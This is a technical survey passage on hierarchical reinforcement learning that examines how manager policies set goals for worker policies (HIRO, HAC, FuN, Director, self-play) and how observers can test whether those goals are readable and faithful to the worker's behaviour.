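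In a setting with many workers, *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further. In its two-level version, each worker learns from the manager's advantage, which measures how much better the task went than the manager's critic predicted. The paper proves that maximising each level's own objective also serves the overall task, so the worker has no separate objective that a goal could work against. But the worker also gets no reward for following its goal, and in HIRO and HAC that reward ties a goal to the state it names.

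### An opponent that sets the goals

In *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues, 2018), the worker, Bob, trains against a policy, Alice, that is rewarded when Bob fails. The manager, Charlie, is added only after Alice and Bob finish training.

1. Alice acts for a fixed number of steps. The state where she stops becomes Bob's goal.
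2. The environment resets to Alice's starting point, and Bob gets slightly more steps than she had.
3. Bob earns 1 if he gets close enough to the goal and 0 if he doesn't. Alice earns 1 minus Bob's reward.
4. If Bob succeeds, another round starts from where the last one ended, up to four rounds per episode. If he fails, the episode ends.

Alice scores highest when she sets goals that Bob can't yet reach, but she can only propose states that she has reached herself, in less time than Bob will have. There is therefore always a known route to the goal, and Bob also trains to imitate the actions Alice took. Once he masters a goal, she has to find a new one. An ordinary manager gains no reward when its worker fails, but it can set any point in the goal space as a goal, even one inside a wall, so Alice may well be the better teacher even though she competes with Bob.

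Alice's goals got harder during training. In a grid world with a locked door, she first proposed simple movements, and later she often picked up the key and went through the door. With the ant, the average distance of her goals grew. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to reward Alice strongly for varied behaviour to keep her goals diverse.

Bob learns a latent goal space through a network φ, which compresses states to three numbers in the grid world and two for the ant. The grid-world goals are absolute, φ(s*) for a target state s*, and the ant's goals are relative, φ(s*) − φ(s). The ant's latent space ended up resembling a map of x and y, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already chosen what it should capture when they defined success as coming within 0.25 units of Alice's final position in x and y.

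Charlie then sets goals in this space, and he and Bob both train on the task reward. On a version of *Ant Gather* with a penalty of −10 for jumping too high, the system scored 0.5 on average. Two flat algorithms and an earlier form of self-play without a manager never got above zero. The learning curves leave out the pretraining steps. No baseline had a worker that practised on randomly chosen reachable states, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from Alice's adversarial goals and how much from practice.

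In a small test of unfamiliar situations, Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave Bob each of four fixed vectors from the learned goal space ten times, for 50 steps at a time. He went in a different direction for each vector and covered at least 6 units on average, although he had never travelled more than 0.7 units in self-play. If the ten runs were back to back, ten moves of 0.7 units would account for the distance. Even so, he did not behave erratically in places he had never visited. His goals were familiar, though, so the test gives little evidence about goals outside the training range.

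### A goal map that keeps moving

Even a well-chosen latent goal can work against the worker, because the goal map changes during training. Suppose a one-dimensional latent space places the end of the first corridor at 2, and the manager sets the goal 2. The ant gets there, and the worker receives 0, the highest possible reward. Training then updates the map, which now places the end of the corridor at 3, so the goal 2 refers to somewhere else, perhaps halfway down the corridor. Under the new map the reward should have been −1, so a worker that learns from the stored reward of 0 learns to stop in the wrong place.

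A system can recompute old rewards by running the stored states through the new map. The stored goals are harder to repair because the manager chose them under the old map. The manager's problem also changes, but after a delay. The same goal vector keeps producing the same movement until the worker adapts to its new reward, and then the manager's old records become misleading.

Raw coordinates don't have this problem, because (16, 9) is the same place throughout training. For latent goals, the damage depends on the type of goal. If an update adds 1 to every latent position, absolute goals all point to the wrong places, but relative goals are unaffected because the shift cancels out. If an update changes the scale of the space, relative goals become wrong too, and only directional goals still work. A rotation breaks all three. FuN's directional goals are the most robust of the three, which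 may partly explain why they did better than points in the same space.

Few measurements of this drift have been published. In the paper on HLPS, the probabilistic goal map, Wang and colleagues plotted the latent space at several stages of training on *Ant Fall*, with a sparse reward and noise in the ant's position. HLPS's space showed no significant change from 5 million steps onwards. The spaces learned by LESSON and HESS kept shifting, and their goals often lay far from the paths that the ant took. HESS had a further problem because its exploration bonus depends on how often the agent has visited each part of the latent space, and these counts lose their meaning when the space shifts. These findings all come from inspecting plots. The drift could easily be quantified, for instance as the average distance that a fixed set of states moves between two checkpoints, relative to the size of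 the space.

It is harder still to say how much performance a stable map gains. HLPS beat LESSON and HESS, but it differs from them in more than stability. Wang and colleagues' ablation compared three versions:

- A version without either the probabilistic map or their training objective did worst.
- Adding the probabilistic map, with an objective like LESSON's, improved it a great deal.
- The full system did slightly better again.

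Smoothing the map therefore accounts for most of the gain, although it might help by generalising better to new places as well as by reducing drift. In another test, fitting the map's parameters to longer stretches of experience sped up learning between about 1 and 7 million steps but made little difference to the final score. Wang and colleagues attribute the faster learning to steadier parameters early on, when drift should hurt most.

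An agent that started training on *Ant Push* with the map and worker from *Ant Fall* learned faster and performed better by the end of training than one that started from scratch. The transferred worker can already walk, so the gain can't be credited to the map alone.

Some systems, such as HIQL, avoid drift by freezing the map before the policies use it. But Nachum, Gu and colleagues trained their contrastive map alongside both policies, starting with the poor experience of an untrained ant, and the map still came close to the ant's x and y coordinates. So drift need not prevent learning when the map has a good objective of its own. A clean test of drift would train the policies twice on one learned map, once with the map frozen at its final state and once while it is still changing.

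### Goals as triggers

If a goal is an identifier for a behaviour, as Nachum, Gu and colleagues propose, the manager can succeed by setting a goal state that would be useless to reach. For example, it may set the goal "five units north" because the worker responds by turning the corner. The worker earns a poor reward each time. If it ever learns to go north instead, the goal will no longer make it turn the corner, so the worker's progress will hurt the system's performance.

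How easily a manager can set goals that work against the worker depends much more on how the manager trains than on whether the goals are latent or raw. This is easiest in HIRO, because its relabelling can credit an outcome to a goal far from where the ant ended up. HAC's hindsight actions mostly prevent it, and FuN's training rule discourages it whenever the reward was better than expected. CHER penalises misleading goals by counting the worker's losses against the manager.

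The clearest case of a goal vector changing its meaning is in the self-play system. While Bob trains with Alice on the ant, his relative goal is recalculated at every step and shrinks as he gets closer, so it marks where he should stop. Charlie holds the same vector constant for 50 steps, so in effect it now means "keep going this way". At that stage, neither policy is rewarded for reaching the goal location, because both train on the task reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' evidence that goals match locations comes from the end of self-play, before this training starts.

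None of these papers tests whether a successful manager sets goal states that would hurt its performance if the worker reached them. Nachum, Gu and colleagues offer the identifier view as an interpretation that their theory needs, but their experiments don't check it. The nearest evidence is that SAGA's manager succeeded on mazes with goals that the worker didn't reach. This evidence is indirect, because goals too far away in the right direction would give the same result.

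A simulator allows a direct test. At each decision, the experimenter would place the ant in the manager's goal state, let the trained system continue from there, and compare the resulting task reward with the reward it earns from the state the worker actually reached. If the goal states consistently led to less reward, the goals would be working as triggers. The test needs goals that specify a complete state, or close to it, so it would suit HAC and HIRO better than a system with latent goals, where many states can map to the same latent point.

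## What an observer can read from a goal

A goal is *readable* if a person can say what would count as meeting it, and *faithful* if it predicts what the worker will do next and reflects why the manager chose it. When a manager uses a goal as a trigger, a person can understand the goal and still expect the wrong behaviour.

Whether an observer can interpret a goal is separate from whether the goal predicts the agent's behavior. In Wang and colleagues' tests of SAGA, an observer could have marked HIRO's targets on a floor plan of the sparse maze, but the ant ended up far from them. FuN's goals are lists of numbers without names or units, yet holding one fixed in *Seaquest* keeps the submarine in a particular part of the screen.

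### Searching for the state that matches a direction

Each of FuN's goals is a direction in a learned space, so it doesn't specify a place in the game. Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore looked for the place in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* that each goal seemed to point to.

1. At each step t of play, they recorded the latent state s_t and the goal g_t.
2. Among the later states, they found the state s_t′ with the highest cos(s_t′ − s_t, g_t).
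3. For each frame of the game, they counted how many earlier goals it matched best.

A few frames matched a large number of goals. They showed useful waypoints toward the first reward, which the agent gets for picking up the key. Two of these waypoints, the ladder and the key, were roughly the places chosen by hand as subgoals in an earlier system.

The search shows that FuN's goals were consistent, because many goals from different moments matched the same frame. It is much weaker evidence about what the goals mean, since the search always returns a best match, even a poor one. Suppose the latent space has 256 dimensions and the later states lie in 1,000 random directions from the current one. The best match for a random goal would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, or an angle of about 78 degrees. The published plot gives the number of matches for each frame but not the cosines,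 so a reader can't tell close matches from poor ones.

An uninformative manager can also produce consistent results. If it issued the same direction at every step, the search would probably keep returning the same few frames, those whose latent states lie furthest along that direction. Running the search on random goals, or on goals from a different episode, would show how tall the bars get by chance.

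The search also considers only states the agent later visited, so it cannot show a goal the worker failed to reach. If the manager had directed the agent left and the agent had gone right to the key, the search would still pick a frame from the route to the key. FuN trains its goals to predict movement over the next ten steps, but Vezhnevets and colleagues mention no such limit on the search, so a match may come from much later in the episode.

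### Holding one goal fixed

Vezhnevets and colleagues also ran a stronger test by changing the goals and observing the agent's behaviour. In *Seaquest*, they gave the worker one constant goal for a whole episode, kept only the image of the submarine from each frame, and averaged the frames into a heat map of its position. Different goals produced heat maps centred on different parts of the screen, and one goal sent the submarine up for air. In the water maze, they drew random goals, held each one for 200 steps, and plotted the agent's path in a separate colour for each goal.

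These runs show that the goal affects what the worker does. Normal play doesn't make this clear, because FuN's worker also learns from the task reward and could head for the key without the manager's help. FuN's training rule would then turn the manager's goals towards wherever the worker was already going, so goals and movements would agree closely even if the goals had almost no influence. Only an experiment that changes the goal can rule this out.

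The runs are limited evidence about ordinary play. The worker acts on the sum of its last ten goals, which is about three times as long for ten identical goals as for ten unrelated ones, so a fixed goal may affect the worker more strongly than the manager's goals normally do. It is also unclear how the *Seaquest* goal was chosen. The paper's text says it was sampled from the goals the manager had issued during play, but the figure's caption calls it a random goal. If it was random, it may be a direction the manager never chooses. FuN's worker does train with some random goals, because the manager issues one with a small probability at each step to explore, but these are summed with the manager's other recent goals.

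The heat maps show where the submarine went, but not whether it was shooting, what it was avoiding, or whether the latent state moved in the direction of the goal. A person chose the label "swimming up for air" after looking at the maps. FuN's worker samples its actions from a probability distribution, so an observer also needs several runs per goal to separate the goal's effect from chance. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had such repeated runs for their self-play system.

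### Goals drawn as poses and boxes

With raw-state goals, an observer can draw the goal directly in the simulator. Nachum and colleagues drew HIRO's goals as a blue figure showing the position and orientation the manager set for the ant's torso and limbs. In their example from a successful run, the goals move in sequence as the ant pushes a block aside and heads for the target, and a viewer can follow the plan without knowing the algorithm.

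The drawing makes the goal look more exact than it is. Nachum and colleagues raised the blue figure above the ant to make it visible, so the picture doesn't show the height in the manager's goal. The orientation part of a HIRO goal usually isn't a valid rotation, so a drawing program has to convert it into one before displaying the body. Most importantly, a viewer will naturally assume that the position of the figure's legs matters. But on the navigation tasks, the legs' position has little effect on either policy's reward until the torso has arrived, so their angles in the drawing may be arbitrary.

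Levy and colleagues drew HAC's goals as simple shapes. Their picture of the three-level ant makes the nesting of goals easy to see, with a yellow box for the task's goal, a green box for the state the top policy set for the middle one, and a purple box for the state the middle policy set for the bottom one. For the inverted pendulum, they used a yellow sphere for the task's goal and a purple sphere for the goal the manager set.

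HAC's drawings leave out more of the goal than HIRO's do. HAC's goal for the ant is a full state that includes joint positions and velocities, but the box drawn for it marks only a place. The ant could reach the box and still miss its goal because a leg was moving too fast. The pendulum's sphere doesn't show velocity either. In HAC's grid worlds, the state is just a cell, so a coloured square shows the entire goal.

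### Goals decoded into images

Director's goals are latent, but its world model includes a network that turns latent states back into images. Hafner and colleagues used it to display the goals. The table compares these images with what the worker did.

| Task | What the decoded goals showed | What the worker did |
|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | A purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind the object | Walked through the maze and onto the object |
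| Small maze in DeepMind Lab | The animation that plays when the agent collects the object and teleports | Collected the object |
| *Crafter*, a survival game | More wood and stone in the inventory display, wooden tools, a cave, and a shelter at nightfall | Collected wood and made a pickaxe and a sword |
| Two-legged walker | A forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground and a shifted floor pattern | Stood up and walked |
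| Humanoid | An extended pose with open arms | Made energetic jumps forward |
| *Pong* | A higher score on the display | Outplayed the opponent |
| Object collection in DeepMind Lab | Good objects to collect | Reached them, whatever the wall textures |

The ant maze is the clearest case in which an observer can predict behavior from the goals. The images show a sequence of landmarks, from which a viewer would correctly guess the ant's route. In *Pong*, the goal is just as easy to read, but a viewer can't tell from it how the worker will move its paddle. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often chose goals that left such details to the worker when the task was easy for the worker to learn.

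The humanoid shows that reading the pictures literally can be misleading. Its goal is pictured as a figure with open arms, which does not suggest a series of forward jumps. Hafner and colleagues note that the latent goal can contain velocities, which a still image cannot show, so the goal may well have included fast forward movement. The picture is also consistent with the manager having found that this pose makes the worker jump, whether or not the pose itself is useful.

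The decoder produces an image for any vector, just as FuN's search returns a frame for any goal. Because the decoder learned from real scenes, its output tends to look like a real scene, whether or not the worker can reach it. Even when the state is reachable, the image isn't a forecast of the next eight steps. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often learned to choose the most distant goals the worker could achieve, and that in the ant maze it set fewer intermediate goals as training went on.

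The picture also doesn't show which parts of the scene matter. Director's reward is the dot product of the goal and the latent state, after dividing both by the longer of their lengths, so large entries in the goal count far more than small ones. Suppose a goal has two entries, 10 for the presence of a balloon and 1 for the texture of a wall. If the worker reaches the balloon but the wall has the opposite texture, the state is (10, −1) and the reward is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98. The decoder might still draw the wall in full detail. This could explain why the worker reached the balloons regardless of the walls, although Hafner and colleagues say only that it had learned to focus on the achievable parts of its goals. They suggest that future managers could mark the relevant parts of a goal with a mask, which would also show an observer which parts matter.

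Hafner and colleagues argue that decoded goals could help people audit failures afterwards, and perhaps intervene if a person or program monitors the goals as the agent runs. They support this with selected episodes but give no count of how often the images predicted what the worker did. Their case is stronger because the worker in the standard version of Director earns no task reward, so it can learn a task only by pursuing the manager's goals. The goals must therefore carry information about the task, though a person may not be able to see it in the decoded image.

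### Plotting the learned space against the real one

An observer can also inspect the goal map itself. Nachum, Gu and colleagues recorded an ant walking through the ⊃-shaped maze and plotted its path in several two-dimensional latent spaces. In the space learned with their contrastive objective, the path looked much like the corridor, even when the ant's position came from a small top-down image. A variational autoencoder and another standard method, trained on the same kind of experience, did not recover the shape.

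An observer can use a plot like this to interpret the manager's goals. If the manager sets the goal (3, 7), the observer can find the part of the path near (3, 7) and see where the ant was. The plot shows visited states rather than goals, so it doesn't help interpret a goal far from all of them. The observer can at least see when a goal is that far away, which FuN's search in a larger space would hide. The method only works when there are just two or three dimensions to plot.

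In the maze where the ant pushes a block, the learned space mostly tracks the block's position. Nachum, Gu and colleagues tested this at four moments in a successful run by changing the ant's coordinates in the observation and plotting how far the latent point moved, then doing the same with the block's coordinates. Early in the episode, the latent point responded more evenly to the two.

A goal is harder to read when a latent dimension mixes several coordinates. Suppose one dimension equals 0.9 times the block's x coordinate plus 0.3 times the ant's. A goal of increasing it by 0.9 could mean moving the block one unit or the ant three units. If the ant's coefficient later falls to 0.1, the ant would have to move nine units to produce the same change. An observer who knows the coefficients can work out the options, but can't tell from the goal alone which one the worker will take.

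### Measuring whether the worker meets the goal

The simplest check on faithfulness is to compare the goal with the state the worker reaches. HAC's goal tests make this comparison during training for 30% of the goals. A full-length episode of the three-level ant contains up to 100 goals from the middle policy, which gives about 30 tests. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 30 tests has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The measured rate also depends on HAC's hand-set thresholds, since a looser threshold counts more attempts as successes even if the worker behaves the same way.

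For raw coordinates, Wang and colleagues give the most detailed figures on the distance between the goal and the state the worker reached, covering SAGA, HRAC and HIRO. For Director, Sharma and colleagues found that the worker rarely reached its goal. The original FuN and HIRO papers don't report this distance, although every run produced the data needed to calculate it.

A final gap is hard to interpret without knowing how far away the goal was at the start. A worker that ends two units from its goal has made no net progress if the goal started two units away, but has covered 80% of the distance if it started ten units away. The fraction of the distance covered, 1 − (final gap / initial gap), accounts for this. HIRO's gap of 14.14 on the sparse maze equals the longest goal its manager could set in x and y, so the fraction was probably close to zero.

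Straight-line distance is also a poor measure when walls are in the way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the worker's reward in *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*. If the goal is the far end of the ⊃-shaped maze, the ant must first move away from it, and an observer watching only the straight-line distance would wrongly conclude that the worker was not pursuing the goal.

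G4RL builds a graph of the states the agent has visited and trains a network to score a pair of states higher the more often the agent has moved directly between them. It adds this score to the rewards of both the manager and the worker. An observer could use the same score to judge whether a goal is a neighbour of the current state. The score would be less useful for distant goals, because the network's training target is zero for any two states without a direct link, whether they are 5 steps apart or 50. The graph also treats every move as reversible, which is wrong for a block that has fallen into a chasm.

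### Swapping the goal

A small gap can still mislead. Suppose the ant at (16, 4) is walking north because that is the only thing it has learned to do. If the manager sets the goal "one unit north", the ant meets it, and the gap is zero. The goal predicted the behaviour but did not cause it. To find out whether the worker follows its goals, an experimenter has to change them from the same starting point:

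1. Save the simulator's state at a moment when the manager sets a goal.
2. Let the worker pursue that goal for c steps, and record where it ends up.
3. Restore the saved state, and give the worker a different goal that it could also reach, such as one unit south.
4. Check whether each end state is closer to the goal that the worker had in that run than to the other goal.

With two goals, an ant that ignores them and always walks north will pass the test half the time, so chance is 50%. The same test works for latent goals if the experimenter measures distance in the latent space or with the worker's own reward. The experimenter can also test one entry of a goal at a time. Changing only the ankle angle in a HIRO goal would show whether the ankle ever responds, and so whether the legs in the drawing indicate anything about how the worker will move.

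The fixed-goal runs in *Seaquest* come closest to this test among the inspections of FuN, HIRO, HAC and Director. They gave the same worker different goals but didn't restore a saved state, so the submarine met different enemies in different runs. In a related test, Hyeon and colleagues replaced the manager's goals with perfect ones, and the worker with the value-based map still often failed because it couldn't interpret them.

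### Why the manager chose the goal

None of these tests shows why the manager chose a goal. A manager trained with a critic picks goals that the critic rates highly, so the critic's ratings are the most direct evidence. In HAC's runs without goal testing, for example, the critic wrongly gave high ratings to unreachable goals, where it had no data. Someone looking only at the goals might have mistaken this error for planning far ahead.

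An observer can also use ratings to find which features of a goal mattered, by changing one entry of the goal and checking whether the rating changes. If HIRO's critic gives "five units north" and "ten units north" the same rating, the manager's choice of ten doesn't show how far the ant needs to go. The swap test also changes the goal, but it looks at the worker instead of the rating.

Director's manager may choose a goal for reasons other than the task, because it earns a novelty bonus as well as the task reward. If a decoded goal shows an unfamiliar wall, the manager may have chosen it because the wall lies on the way to the target or just because the agent has rarely seen it. Director has a separate critic for each reward, so an observer could simulate the worker pursuing the goal in the world model and compare the two critics' value estimates for the state it reaches. Hafner and colleagues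 instead interpreted the goals from the decoded images.

### What raw coordinates gain

Goals in raw coordinates are much easier to inspect. If the manager's goal is "five units north", a person can read it at once, and a program can check whether the ant reached it by subtracting the ant's starting position from its position ten steps later. Interpreting a latent goal also requires the goal map, a decoder or a search, and an argument that the decoder or search is accurate. Because the map changes during training, interpreting old goals requires a saved copy of the map from when they were set.

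Raw-state goals are easier to read, which makes their faithfulness easier to test but no more likely. In the SAGA comparison, HIRO's goals were plain coordinates, so an observer could see that they were poor predictions. A drifting or badly trained latent space could have hidden the failure. But a goal in metres already looks like an explanation, so an observer may skip the test. If the manager uses "five units north" to make the worker turn a corner, reading the goal literally gives the wrong explanation.

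The readability of a goal also depends on how many coordinates it has. A goal in x and y has two entries, and both are worth pursuing in a maze. HIRO's 15 entries include eight joint angles, which are readable one at a time but may have no effect for most of the horizon. HAC's full-state goals add velocities, which a person can read as numbers but will struggle to picture. When the state is an image, raw coordinates would be pixels, and Director's decoded images are about as readable as a raw goal could be. Raw coordinates therefore have the largest advantage when a person has already narrowed the goal space to a few familiar quantities, and much of the readability comes from that choice.

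Recent papers on latent goals have mostly measured performance. Xiang and Liu (2026) report success rates and speed for goals in a frozen world model, and Chadha (2026) reports training error for directional goals in a puzzle-solving network. These results don't show whether a person could interpret the goals. A manager that wrote its goals in text would not need a decoder, but a clear sentence, like a clear decoded picture, may not describe what the worker is doing. The worker might respond to only one word of "climb down the ladder and take the key", or ignore the sentence and follow the task reward. A text goal can be tested in the same way as a vector, by replacing it from the same saved state and checking whether the worker's behaviour changes to match.
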